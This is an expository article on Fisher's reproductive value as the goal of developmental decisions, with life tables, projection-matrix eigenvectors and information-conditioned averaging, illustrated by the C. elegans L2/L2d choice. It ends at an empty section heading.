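# Reproductive value as the goal of developmental decisions

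## What reproductive value is and how Fisher defined it

Reproductive value measures how much an animal of a given kind contributes, on average, to the ancestry of a distant future population. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised it in the 1920s to weight people of different ages in a census. Conservation biologists now use it to help decide which animals to harvest or move. Evolutionary biologists use it as the goal of an animal's decisions. In their models, a good decision leaves the animal with as much reproductive value as its circumstances allow.

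Some of these decisions concern how an animal grows. About fifteen hours after hatching, at the end of its first larval stage, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* becomes either an L2, which can only continue growing towards reproductive adulthood, or an L2d, which can also turn into a dauer. A dauer is a resistant resting larva that survives for months without food. The L2d takes three to seven hours longer than the L2 to reach the next stage of ordinary growth, and the worm may die during that time. In *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d*, Avery (2014) modelled which form a larva should take in which conditions. He first had to decide what a good choice would maximise.

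The number of offspring cannot serve as the goal of developmental decisions because offspring differ in value. Avery points out that an adult worm about to lay 20 eggs is worth at least 20 times as much as a single egg in the same place, although each counts as one individual. A larva close to starvation is worth less than a well-fed larva of the same age. Value also depends on surroundings. A worm that finds a rotting apple early may leave thousands of dauers, but most of them will die without breeding, since the world's population of these worms is roughly constant.

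The timing of offspring also affects how fast a population grows. Suppose newborns of two types of animal can each expect two offspring in a lifetime, but one type breeds only at age one and the other only at age two. The early breeders double every year and the late breeders every two years. After ten years, a newborn founder of the early type has 1,024 newborn descendants, and one of the late type has 32. *Evolutionary Entropy Shapes Reproductive Lifespan in Age-Structured Populations* (2026) makes the general point that early and delayed reproduction can give the same lifetime total of offspring but different growth factors.

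Counting grandchildren instead has the same problem, because grandchildren also differ in age and prospects. Counting descendants much later avoids it. If survival and birth rates stay constant, then in nearly all life histories the descendants of any founder eventually reach the same mix of ages, whatever the founder's age, so their numbers can be compared directly. Reproductive value is proportional to the expected number of these distant descendants. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* expresses this in genetic terms, as the expected contribution to the gene pool of future generations.

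### The life table and the growth rate

Fisher adapted his method for calculating reproductive value from life insurance. A life table lists, for each age $x$, the proportion $l_x$ of newborns that live to that age. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, Fisher (1930) used the example of a population in which 88 per cent of people reach the age of 20 and 80 per cent reach 40. Because a life table covers only deaths, he added a second table for births, in which $b_x$ is the rate at which an individual of age $x$ reproduces. Since every child has two parents, he counted half of each child towards each parent. Counting only females and their daughters serves the same purpose and makes the examples simpler.

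The product $l_x b_x$ is the rate of reproduction that a newborn can expect at age $x$, allowing for the chance that it dies first. Added up over all ages, it gives the expected number of offspring in a lifetime. A population grows if that number is above one and shrinks if it is below one, but the speed depends on timing as well. The growth rate $m$ is the number that satisfies

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-mx}\, l_x b_x \, dx = 1.$$

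The equation accounts for today's births by the age of the parents. In a population that has been growing steadily at rate $m$, the number of births $x$ years ago was $e^{-mx}$ times today's number. A fraction $l_x$ of those babies are alive now, and they reproduce at rate $b_x$. Summed over all ages, their offspring must equal today's births, which are the 1 on the right-hand side. Exactly one real value of $m$ satisfies the equation. Fisher named it the Malthusian parameter, after Thomas Malthus and his law of geometric increase. *Another Way to Calculate Fitness from Life History Variables* traces the equation back before Fisher, to Leonhard Euler in 1760 and Alfred Lotka in 1907.

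Fisher explained $m$ by comparing a birth to a loan. The newborn borrows one life and repays it through the births of its own offspring. A late repayment is worth less than an early one, and $m$ is the interest rate at which the expected repayments exactly cover the loan. In a declining population, this rate is negative.

### The formula for the value of an age

The same comparison gives a value to an animal of any age. One takes the offspring that it can still expect and works out their present worth at the interest rate $m$:

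$$\frac{v_x}{v_0} = \frac{e^{mx}}{l_x}\int_x^\infty e^{-mt}\, l_t b_t \, dt.$$

Here $v_x$ is the reproductive value at age $x$ and $v_0$ that of a newborn, so the ratio expresses the older animal's value in newborns. The integral starts at $x$ because offspring already produced are individuals with their own reproductive values. Inside it, $l_t b_t$ is the reproduction a newborn can expect at the later age $t$. Dividing by $l_x$ accounts for the animal having already survived to age $x$, so $l_t/l_x$ is its chance of living from $x$ to $t$. The two exponentials combine into $e^{-m(t-x)}$, which discounts each future birth by the population's growth between now and then. A textbook exercise, *Reproductive Value* (2020), describes this effect as dilution. A baby born next year is a smaller share of a growing population, just as a dollar received next year buys a smaller share of a growing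 economy. In a shrinking population, later births count for more.

Before the age of first breeding, all of the animal's reproduction lies ahead, so the integral equals 1 by the definition of $m$, and the value is $e^{mx}/l_x$ newborns. If the population is stationary, this is $1/l_x$. Fisher applied this in a letter to *Nature*, *Mortality Amongst Plants and Its Bearing on Natural Selection* (1930). The botanist E. J. Salisbury had argued that natural selection in plants acts almost entirely on the juvenile stages, because almost all deaths occur then. Fisher replied that young plants of different ages differ in value. If one seed in 10 reaches a first stage of growth, one in 100 a second and one in 1,000 a third, then single plants at those stages are worth 10, 100 and 1,000 seeds. Removing one plant at the third stage changes the next generations as much as removing 1,000 seeds.

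Measured populations also show such differences. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* reports peak reproductive values of 6.54 for larvae, 12.35 for pupae and 126.12 for adult females in house flies from one dairy. Reproductive value can thus be calculated using an animal's stage, size or food reserves instead of its age.

### A worked life table

Many animals breed once a year, and for them a sum over years replaces the integral. The population multiplies each year by the growth factor $g = e^m$. The sum also depends on when in the year the population is counted. *Reproductive Value* explains that it includes the current year's births if the count comes just before breeding and excludes them if it comes just after.

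Suppose that half of all newborn females reach age one, a quarter reach age two and none reach age three. A one-year-old has one daughter and a two-year-old has two. A newborn can expect ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1 daughter in her lifetime, so the population replaces itself, with $m = 0$ and $g = 1$. Just before breeding, a two-year-old is worth two newborns because she is about to produce two. A one-year-old is also worth two newborns, because she is about to produce one and has an even chance of surviving to produce two more next year.

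If births double at both ages and survival stays the same, the equation for the growth factor becomes $1/g + 1/g^2 = 1$, and its positive solution is $g = 1.618$. The two-year-old is worth four newborns. The one-year-old has two daughters now and an even chance of having four next year. Because next year's daughters join a population 1.618 times as large, her value is 2 + 2/1.618 = 3.24.

| Age | Proportion alive | Daughters, original rates | Value in newborns | Daughters, doubled rates | Value in newborns |
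|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.24 |
| 2 | ¼ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

One-year-olds and two-year-olds had equal reproductive value in the stationary population, but in the growing one the two-year-old's is 24 per cent higher. Each can expect four more daughters, and the two-year-old will have all of hers at once, while the one-year-old has to wait for half of hers.

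Schoen (2011), in *Age-specific growth, reproductive values, and intrinsic r*, describes reproductive value at a given age as the amount still owed on Fisher's loan. In the growing population, a newborn owes one life. After a year at 61.8 per cent interest the debt is 1.618, and since only half of the borrowers are still alive, each survivor owes 3.24. She repays two with this year's daughters and still owes 1.24. Another year of interest raises that to 2, and with half of the remaining borrowers dead, each two-year-old owes four, which she repays with her four daughters.

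Some textbooks leave out the growth term. The formula in Oxford University Press' *How does the reproductive value change over the lifespan?* adds up expected future births without discounting them, which is correct only when $m = 0$. For the growing population, it would give the one-year-old and the two-year-old four births each, even though their reproductive values differ.

For longer life tables, one has to find $m$ by trial or by computer. A common shortcut is to divide the logarithm of expected lifetime offspring by the average age at which mothers give birth, but this gives only a first guess. In the worked example in *Reproductive Value*, it gives 0.72. Births discounted at that rate add up to 1.07 instead of 1, so the true rate is somewhat higher.

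### Birth records and the Australian curve

Fisher (1927) defined reproductive value in *The Actuarial Treatment of Official Birth Records*, three years before the book that biologists usually credit, and used the same $l_x$, $b_x$, $m$ and $v_x$. He wanted British birth registrations to record the ages of parents, so that one could work out which occupations were replacing themselves. For that reason he counted fathers and sons. The value of a male, set at one for a newborn, rises as he survives the dangers of childhood, peaks at about 20 and falls to zero when he can have no more children. Fisher wrote that these values give the share of a remote generation's ancestry that each age class will represent. He added that a shipload of adolescent emigrants carries a much larger potential population than its number of passengers, while a shipload of elderly people carries almost none.

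The book plots reproductive value by age for women in Australia around 1911. From the birth and death rates of the time, Fisher calculated $m$ = 0.01231 a year, equivalent to compound interest of about 1¼ per cent. (The 1927 paper had put Australia's growth at under 1 per cent. The book's figure is for women only, and Fisher noted that the rate for men, or for both sexes together, would be lower because more men than women had immigrated.) A woman's reproductive value peaked between the ages of 18 and 19. If future births were not discounted, it would have peaked at 16, when she could expect slightly more future children. But those children were further off, and at this rate a birth ten years away counts for only 0.88 of a birth today. A newborn girl's value was lower still, because her children were even further off and she might die before having any.

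Fisher noticed that human death rates run roughly opposite to this curve. They are lowest at about twelve, which he thought was close to the age of highest value in societies where girls married at puberty. He took this as a sign that selection had shaped the ages at which people die. The match is suggestive but loose, and it comes from a single species.

### Why total value grows steadily

A head count can mislead about growth when the mix of ages is unusual. Fisher showed that total reproductive value, which counts each individual at the reproductive value for its age, grows at exactly the rate $m$ whatever the age structure.

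The proof follows one age group over a short time. The group gains value by reproducing, at the rate $b_x v_0$ per head. It loses value by dying, at the rate $\mu_x v_x$, where $\mu_x$ is the death rate. And the value of each survivor changes as it gets older, at a rate that follows from differentiating the formula:

$$\frac{dv_x}{dx} = (m + \mu_x)\,v_x - b_x v_0.$$

The three add up to $m v_x$ because the births and deaths cancel. Every age group therefore adds value at a rate of $m$ times the value it already has, however many animals it contains.

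The growing population in the worked example shows the same thing in numbers. One population starts with 100 one-year-olds and another with 100 two-year-olds, and we count both every year just before breeding.

| Year | Heads, from one-year-olds | Total value | Heads, from two-year-olds | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 324 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 150 | 524 | 200 | 647 |
| 2 | 250 | 847 | 300 | 1,047 |
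| 3 | 400 | 1,371 | 500 | 1,694 |
| 4 | 650 | 2,218 | 800 | 2,742 |

The head counts grow unevenly, with the second population doubling in its first year and growing by only half in the next. But total value multiplies by 1.618 every year in both populations. The second population starts with 1.24 times the value of the first, and the ratio of their head counts settles towards the same figure, from 1.33 after one year to 1.20, 1.25 and 1.23 in the next three. So the formula correctly gives the ratio of descendants in the distant future, using only current rates of survival and birth.

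Fisher applied the result to Great Britain. The 1921 census showed millions more people than the 1911 census, yet he concluded that the population had begun to decline biologically at some point between the two, because the extra people were at ages with little reproduction ahead of them. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) proposes a more modest use, as a check on fitted population models. Total reproductive value computed from a model's own parameters should grow exponentially even where the head count does not.

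Fisher defined reproductive value both in words and by a formula, and the two agree across years only if population growth is zero, as Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, seem to have been the first to point out. In words, he defined it as a contribution to future ancestry. The contributions of everyone alive in a given year must add up to the whole of that ancestry, so in a growing population each person's share gets smaller from year to year. By the formula, a 40-year-old in 1958 has the same value as a 40-year-old in 1930. The ratio between two animals alive at the same moment is the same under both definitions, and that ratio is what matters for most decisions.

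### Rules and the animals that carry them out

A larva that becomes an L2d and dies during the extra hours has not necessarily chosen badly, even though it leaves no descendants and its sister that became an L2 may leave hundreds. Worms inherit a decision rule, a complete plan for what to do in each state and with each piece of information. Many worms carry the same rule, some of them lucky and some not, and selection favours the rule if its carriers do better on average than the carriers of other rules. To follow the rule, a worm does not need to calculate anything, because an inherited mechanism that turns signals of food and crowding into one form or the other is enough. *Life History Notes* (2019) stresses that models of this kind do not assume that any particular individual decides optimally. They work out the best that an animal could do under given constraints, as a baseline for comparison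 with real animals.

To compare two rules, one has to discount both at the same rate. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* points out that the rate in Fisher's formula for $v_x$ is the growth rate of the population, which equals a rule's own $m$ only when everyone follows that rule. If one discounted each rule at its own $m$, every newborn would have a reproductive value of exactly one, and the comparison could not distinguish the rules. The proper test is whether a rare new rule can spread among animals that follow the established one. Crewe and colleagues define maximisation by this test, so that a rule maximises fitness if no variant could spread against it.

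Suppose a new rule makes females in the growing population skip breeding at age one and have ten daughters at age two. A newborn with this rule can expect 2.5 daughters in her lifetime, compared with 2 under the established rule. But all of them are born after two years of population growth, so she is worth only 2.5/1.618² = 0.95 of an ordinary newborn, and the new rule dies out. In the stationary population, where females have half as many daughters at each age, the same delay produces five daughters at age two. A newborn with the new rule is worth 1.25 ordinary newborns there, and the rule spreads.

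## Calculating the value of each state

Fisher's formula groups animals by age, but an L2 and an L2d that hatched at the same moment have different prospects. To value them, a modeller groups animals by state, meaning everything about an animal and its surroundings that affects its future, and works out what each state leads to.

### Choosing the states

Two animals belong in the same state only if they have the same chances of surviving the next time step, moving into each of the other states, and producing offspring. Animals in the same state can still have different outcomes, as when a predator eats one of two identical larvae.

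A state therefore has to capture everything in an organism's past that helps to predict its future, as de Vries and Caswell (2017) explain in *Demography when history matters*. If a variable is missing, the past still predicts the future among organisms in the same state. They give several examples from field studies. Chestnut trees that grew fast when young died earlier than those that grew slowly. In lesser scaup, a species of duck, a female's earlier breeding success helps to predict whether she will breed again. Canada geese choose their next breeding site partly according to where they bred before their current site. A modeller can check for a missing variable by grouping the organisms in one state by their history and comparing the groups' survival and births.

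One remedy is to use a different variable, as plant ecologists did when they began sorting plants by size instead of age. Another is to add a variable. If the missing variable is hard to measure, something in the animal's or plant's past may stand in for it. For example, a plant's stored reserves are hard to measure, but if reproduction uses them up, researchers can instead record which plants reproduced last year.

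Adding variables quickly increases the number of states. Recording each individual's previous stage as well as its present one turns seven stages into 56 states, because newborns need their own category. With the same amount of data, each estimated probability then rests on fewer individuals. Some variables add states without changing the result. In *Matrix models and sensitivity analysis of populations classified by age and stage*, Caswell (2011) took a model of Scotch broom, an invasive shrub, with seven stages from seed to extra-large adult, and divided each stage into 30 age classes. Survival and reproduction depended only on stage, so the growth factor was 1.268 with either 7 or 210 states.

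Leaving out a distinction that matters can distort the values even if the model gets the numbers of animals right. *The genealogical decomposition of a matrix population model* (Bienvenu, Akçay and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two kinds of adult. One kind survives well but rarely breeds, and is worth 0.16 juveniles. The other breeds prolifically but usually dies soon afterwards, and is worth 4.5. The usual way of merging them into a single adult state preserves the growth factor and the mix of juveniles and adults, but it makes an adult worth 2.3 juveniles, when the true average is about 1.5. Bienvenu and colleagues devised a way of merging that keeps the average correct, and the software package *mpmaggregate*, on R-universe, offers both methods. Neither would help with a juvenile's choice between the two adult forms, because a merged model gives both the same value.

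### The projection matrix

Once the states are fixed, the modeller needs one number for each pair of them. The number $a_{ij}$ is the expected number of animals in state $i$ at the next count for each animal now in state $j$. It includes the animal itself, if it survives and is in state $i$ by then, and any of its offspring in that state. These numbers form the projection matrix $A$, which has a column for each present state and a row for each state at the next count. The numbers depend on what the animals do, so each decision rule has its own matrix.

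Otto and Day (2005), in *A Biologist's Guide to Mathematical Modeling in Ecology and Evolution*, use a model with only two states, juvenile and adult. Suppose that an adult produces 2 juveniles a year and survives the year with probability 0.5, while a juvenile becomes an adult with probability 0.25 and otherwise dies. The matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand column shows that a juvenile leaves, on average, no juveniles and a quarter of an adult after a year. The right-hand column shows that an adult leaves 2 juveniles and half an adult.

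### From the matrix to the values

Let $D_j(t)$ be the expected number of living descendants that an animal in state $j$ has after $t$ steps, counting the animal itself while it lives. Otto and Day find this number by looking at the first step only. After that step, the animal has left $a_{ij}$ animals in each state $i$, and each of these has $t-1$ steps in which to leave descendants of its own:

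$$D_j(t) = \sum_i a_{ij}\, D_i(t-1).$$

In the long run, the number of descendants multiplies by the growth factor $g$ at every step, whatever state the founder was in. So $D_j(t)$ approaches $v_j g^t$, where $v_j$ is a constant that differs between states. This constant is the reproductive value. Putting it into the equation and dividing by $g^t$ gives

$$v_j = \frac{1}{g}\sum_i v_i\, a_{ij}.$$

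The value of a state is the total value of the survivors and offspring it leads to at the next step, divided by $g$. The division allows for population growth during the step, like the interest on Fisher's loan. If the states are ages, substituting the equation into itself year after year gives Fisher's discounted sum.

For all states at once, the equation is $vA = gv$, where $v$ is a row of values, one for each state. Multiplying this row by the matrix $A$ multiplies every value by the same factor, $g$. The row is called a left eigenvector because it stands to the left of the matrix, and $g$ is its eigenvalue. A matrix usually has several eigenvalues, and $g$ is the largest, or dominant, eigenvalue. The others describe patterns that shrink over time relative to the dominant pattern.

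The same matrix gives the stable mix of states. When a population grows steadily, the number of animals in each state multiplies by $g$ at every step, so a column $w$ of these numbers satisfies $Aw = gw$ and is the dominant right eigenvector. Caswell (2010), in *Reproductive value, the stable stage distribution, and the sensitivity*, sets out the two equations side by side. (Some authors interchange the rows and columns of the matrix, and the eigenvectors then change sides. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, do this, so in their notation the right eigenvector holds the values.)

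### Juveniles and adults

For the example, the recursion consists of two equations:

$$g\,v_J = 0.25\,v_A, \qquad g\,v_A = 2\,v_J + 0.5\,v_A.$$

According to the juvenile's equation, an adult is worth $4g$ juveniles. Substituting this into the adult's equation gives $4g^2 - 2g - 2 = 0$, whose positive solution is $g = 1$. The population therefore replaces itself exactly, and an adult is worth 4 juveniles. Each year an adult produces 2 juveniles, worth 1 each, and has an even chance of surviving as an adult worth 4, so her expected value is $2 + 2 = 4$. The stable population has two juveniles for every adult.

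Projecting the population forward confirms these values without using any eigenvectors. The table follows the average number of living descendants of a single founder.

| Year | Juveniles, from one adult | Adults, from one adult | Total, from one adult | Total, from one juvenile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 2.125 | 0.438 |
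| 4 | 1.25 | 0.688 | 1.938 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 1.375 | 0.656 | 2.031 | 0.484 |
| Long run | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the long run, an adult has 2 living descendants on average and a juvenile has 0.5, the same 4 to 1 ratio that the recursion gave. After many years, though, most founders have no living descendants and a few have a great many.

The totals swing above and below their long-run levels, and the gap halves every year. That rate comes from the matrix's other eigenvalue, −0.5. The closer the other eigenvalues are in size to $g$, the longer the swings last. McNamara and colleagues use the same mathematics for a small bird trying to survive the winter, where the states are levels of energy reserves. They report that the mix of reserves among the surviving birds usually settles within about two weeks.

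If adults produce 3 juveniles a year instead of 2, the equation becomes $4g^2 - 2g - 3 = 0$, so $g = 1.151$ and an adult is worth 4.61 juveniles. A juvenile still has one chance in four of becoming an adult, but the population grows by 15 per cent while it matures. After ten years, an adult founder has 9.4 living descendants on average and a juvenile founder has 2.05. If adults produce 1 juvenile a year, the population shrinks, with $g = 0.809$, and an adult is worth 3.24 juveniles.

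The two eigenvectors together also determine how much a small change in survival or reproduction would affect growth. Caswell shows that the effect of a change in $a_{ij}$ is proportional to the value of state $i$, where the animals arrive, times the number of animals in state $j$, where they start. In the stationary example, raising juvenile survival from 0.25 to 0.26 increases $g$ by 0.013. Raising adult survival from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by about half as much, because there are half as many adults.

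Caswell applies the formula to a stage whose survivors can enter either of two other stages. If slightly more of them enter one instead of the other, $g$ changes in proportion to the difference in value between those two stages. A larva that can become an L2 or an L2d is in such a position, although its two paths also differ in how long they take.

### Units and shares

The recursion determines only the ratios between values. Doubling every value gives another solution, so the modeller has to choose a unit. Demographers usually set a newborn's value at one. McNamara and colleagues use an animal with the largest possible energy reserves as their reference. Bienvenu and colleagues scale the values so that the average over the stable mix is one, which makes each value a number of descendants. In the stationary example, this gives 0.5 for a juvenile and 2 for an adult, which are the totals at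 the foot of the table.

On that scale, multiplying a state's value by its share of the population gives the proportion of the distant future population that will descend from individuals now in that state. Adults make up a third of the stable mix, and each has a value of 2, so two-thirds of the distant future population will descend from them. Removing every adult now would make that population two-thirds smaller.

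The zero point is fixed because a dead animal leaves no more descendants and so has a value of zero. Adding the same amount to the value of every living state would preserve the differences between them but make death look worse.

The ratio also doesn't depend on what one counts, once enough time has passed. Counting only adults in the last row of the table gives 0.667 for the adult founder and 0.167 for the juvenile, which is again 4 to 1. Counting by weight would give the same ratio, because both founders' descendants have by then reached the same mix of states.

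In a sexual species, each parent gets credit for half of every offspring, as in Fisher's birth tables, but a surviving parent counts in full, because all of its genes are its own. Crewe and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old animal that has three offspring this year and a 0.9 chance of surviving to the next. Its expected contribution to next year's population is $0.9\,v_{11} + \tfrac{3}{2}v_0$. In the juvenile and adult example, each pair of adults in a sexual species would need to produce four juveniles a year for the matrix entry to be 2. In bees and other insects whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs, a son has no father, so his mother gets full credit for him, while a daughter still counts half towards each parent.

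### When the long-run limit exists

For the numbers of descendants to settle into fixed ratios, the matrix must be primitive, which means that after some number of steps, an animal starting in any state can have descendants in every state. A matrix is not primitive if some states cannot be reached from others or if the population cycles for ever.

States are fully connected if each can lead to every other through survival, reproduction or a chain of both. Parlett, in *Ergodic Properties of Population I*, interprets this to mean that the matrix must describe a single population. If animals on an island never exchange migrants with the mainland, the two groups may grow at different rates, and then there is no fixed ratio between the reproductive values of their members.

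Other breaks in the connections between states do no harm. An animal too old to breed has no path back to any younger state, but its reproductive value is zero if it does not help its relatives, so the modeller can leave it out. Models that combine age and stage nearly always contain unreachable states, such as an extra-large shrub in its first year.

In *On reducibility and ergodicity of population projection matrix models* (2010), Stott, Townley and colleagues examined 652 matrices for 171 species and found that 24.7 per cent were not fully connected. In 15.6 per cent of all the matrices, the long-run growth rate depended on the starting mix of states. They think most matrices of this kind make little biological sense. It is therefore worth checking the connections before calculating any values.

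Lasting cycles arise when every route through the life cycle takes a multiple of the same number of steps. Suppose that adults produce 4 juveniles and then always die, and that juveniles still become adults with probability 0.25. An adult founder then has 4 descendants after one year, 1 after two years, 4 after three, and so on. For a juvenile founder, the numbers are 0.25, 1, 0.25, and so on. The ratio between the two families therefore alternates between 16 and 1. The recursion still has a solution, in which an adult is worth 4 juveniles. Averaging the size of each family over the two-year cycle gives the same ratio, 2.5 to 0.625. The original example has no lasting cycle because some adults survive to breed again.

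### When conditions change

If the matrix stays constant, the eigenvector gives the right weights for any mix of states, however unusual. Fisher's result on total value showed this for age classes. But an unusual mix often changes the matrix. A surplus of adults may eat the food that juveniles need, for example. Weather and seasons can also change the matrix. An animal's value then depends on the conditions its descendants will meet, so no single set of values applies to every year.

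Lion (2018), in *Class Structure, Demography, and Selection*, replaces the fixed values with values that change over time:

$$v_j(t) = \frac{1}{\bar g(t)}\sum_i v_i(t+1)\, a_{ij}(t).$$

Here $a_{ij}(t)$ is the matrix entry for the step that begins at time $t$, and $\bar g(t)$ is the factor by which the whole population grows in that step. One chooses a final date, gives every animal alive then the same value, and works backwards. If the matrix is constant, the values eventually stop changing from one step to the next, and the equation becomes the eigenvector equation.

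The juvenile and adult example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose breeding fails completely in one year but survival stays normal, and every later year is ordinary. After the failure, an adult is worth the usual 4 juveniles. At the start of the failed year, a juvenile has a 0.25 chance of becoming an adult worth 4, so it is worth 1. An adult produces no young that year and has a 0.5 chance of surviving, so it is worth 2, only twice as much as a juvenile. A year earlier, an adult is worth 6 juveniles, because it can breed before the failure, whereas a juvenile would mature just in time for it. The ratio of adult to juvenile value is 3.3 two years before the failed year and 4.4 three years before, and it approaches 4 again further back.

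Lion tested the method on a simulated insect population based on flour beetles. The numbers in each stage kept fluctuating because the beetles ate their own eggs and pupae. The beetles carried a heritable trait that had no effect on survival or reproduction, but its average started higher in adults than in larvae and pupae. The population's average rose and fell as the beetles passed through the stages, which an observer could have mistaken for natural selection. When Lion weighted each beetle by its time-dependent value, the average stayed constant. Fixed values calculated from the average matrix removed only part of the fluctuation. Lion derived the result for large populations that reproduce clonally. Grafen's *The Price equation and reproductive value* builds reproductive value into a general equation for evolutionary change.

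Working backwards requires knowing the future, which is often what a modeller wants to predict. For past data, the later years are already on record. For long-term evolution, Lion assumes that traits evolve slowly compared with changes in population numbers, so the population has time to settle into a steady state or a repeating cycle. In a steady state, the matrix is constant, $g = 1$, and the eigenvector gives the values. In a repeating cycle, such as the seasons, each state has its own value at each point in the cycle. A larva in spring and an otherwise identical larva in autumn can therefore differ in value, and the best way for them to develop may differ too.

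## Averaging over animals that share the same information

In the last section, each state had a reproductive value, but an animal often cannot tell which state it is in. For example, two larvae of the same age and size might be on different apples, one on a rotting apple that will provide food for weeks and the other on an apple that will run out tomorrow. The first larva has a higher reproductive value, but if the larvae cannot detect a difference between the apples, both will develop in the same way. The value that matters for their decision is therefore an average over larvae on both kinds of apple.

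This average is a conditional expectation, meaning the average of a quantity over only those cases that fit certain known facts. The average throw of a fair die is 3.5, for example, but the average of the throws that come up even is 4. For a larva, the known facts are its information: everything that its senses, memory and body make available at the moment of choice. To find its value, one takes all the animals in the population with the same information, counts the descendants that each has at some distant date, and averages the counts. Avery writes this as

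$$v(I) = \lim_{T \to \infty} E[\,C(T) \mid I\,].$$

Here $C(T)$, with C for "clan", is the number of an animal's descendants at time $T$, and $I$ is its information. $E$ stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The limit takes $T$ far enough into the future that temporary advantages, such as being born close to food, even out. Avery assumes a steady-state population. For a growing population, one would first divide $C(T)$ by $g^T$.

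McNamara and colleagues also define reproductive value as a conditional expectation, but theirs is conditional on the animal's state. Their decision rules assign an action to each state at each time, which assumes that the animal can respond to everything the state includes. That is reasonable for a bird's own energy reserves but less so for the amount of food left in an apple. When information falls short of the state, the value is a weighted average:

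$$v(I) = \sum_s P(s \mid I)\, v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is the value of state $s$ and $P(s \mid I)$ is the proportion of animals with information $I$ that are in that state.

### Two reasons for averaging

One reason to average is that the number of descendants a single animal leaves is a poor measure of its prospects, however many generations later they are counted. In a finite population where each animal has only one parent, family lines die out by chance until every living animal descends from the same founder. Each founder's number of living descendants is then either zero or the size of the whole population.

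*A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) proves that, in the absence of selection, each founder's chance of being that common ancestor is proportional to its reproductive value. In the proof, a family's share of the population's total reproductive value goes up and down by chance, but the share's expected value never changes. The share must eventually reach 0 or 1, so the probability that it reaches 1 equals the family's starting share.

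Suppose the stationary population from the last section always contains 200 juveniles, each with a reproductive value of 1, and 100 adults, each with a reproductive value of 4, for a total of 600. An adult has a 4 in 600 chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, and a juvenile has a 1 in 600 chance. Multiplying these chances by the population of 300 gives averages of 2 descendants for an adult and 0.5 for a juvenile, the same long-run figures as the matrix gave.

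Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, calculates such chances for animals that differ only in where they live. The simplest example has three animals in a row. At each step, a randomly chosen animal produces an offspring that replaces one of its parent's neighbours. The middle animal has a two in three chance of being replaced at each step, because offspring from either end can only go there. Each end animal has a one in six chance. All three reproduce equally often, yet the middle animal has a one in five chance of becoming the common ancestor, while each end animal has a two in five chance.

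In species where each animal has two parents, an individual's genetic share of later generations eventually stabilizes. *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations* reports that the expected shares of song sparrows on one island were nearly stable about 13 years after hatching. But a bird's share still depends on luck, such as whether a hawk caught it in its second year.

The other reason for averaging, which would hold even without luck, is that animals with the same rule and the same information make the same choice, including those for which it turns out badly. The rule's success therefore depends on their average result. Fisher averaged over everyone of the same age and sex because he was interested in how selection acts at different ages, whereas Avery is interested in worms' decisions and so averages over worms with the same information.

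A rule could also choose at random, so that, for example, 30 per cent of animals with the same information take one form and the rest take the other. Their average reproductive value would then lie between the averages for the two forms, so mixing could never do better than the better form alone. This holds if chance affects each animal independently, as Avery assumes, but it can fail if the same chance events affect a whole population.

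Crewe and colleagues find a similar role for averages in population genetics. They score each animal by comparing its contribution with the average for its class. An animal that contributes the average amount scores zero, and one that contributes twice that amount scores one. In their model, the effect of natural selection on gene frequencies depends only on the expected value of this score over all the uncertainties.

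### A choice between two forms

Suppose a larva can either commit to fast growth or take a more cautious form. Committing is worth 3 newborns in a rich place and 0.5 in a poor one, while the cautious form is worth 1.5 in both. Half of the larvae that face this choice are in rich places. In some populations, the larvae can also smell a cue. There, 80 per cent of those in rich places smell "rich" and 80 per cent of those in poor places smell "poor".

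| Form | In a rich place | In a poor place | Average without a cue | After a "rich" cue | After a "poor" cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without the cue, the best rule is to commit, which is worth 1.75 on average. Of the larvae that smell the "rich" cue, 80 per cent are in rich places, so committing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 to them. For those that smell the "poor" cue, committing is worth only 1.0, so the cautious form is better, at 1.5. Half of the larvae smell each cue, so the average under the best rule is 2.0. If every larva knew where it was, the average would be 2.25.

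A modeller can go wrong by assuming that animals know things they don't. Of 1,000 larvae with the cue, 500 detect the "rich" smell and commit, 400 of them in rich places and 100 in poor ones. An observer who can see the places would know that each of the 100 would have been worth 1 newborn more in the cautious form, but the larvae know only the smell. If all 500 became cautious, those in poor places would gain 100 newborns in total and those in rich places would lose 600.

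This error also overstates the value of reaching the decision. Suppose that at an earlier stage the animal could take a different path worth 2.1. With an 80 per cent accurate cue, the undecided larva is worth only 2.0, so the other path is better. A modeller who assumed the larva would know for certain which place it was in would value it at 2.25 and wrongly reject that path.

The opposite error is to average over animals that have different information. Averaged over all 1,000 larvae, committing is worth 1.75 and the cautious form 1.5, so a model that omits the cue predicts that every larva should commit. The 500 larvae that smell the "poor" cue would then be worth 1.0 each instead of 1.5, and the overall average would fall from 2.0 to 1.75.

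To avoid both errors, a modeller has to find out what can affect the choice when the animal makes it. A smell is not part of a larva's information if only adults can detect it, or if it reaches the larva after its choice has become irreversible.

### Finding the weights

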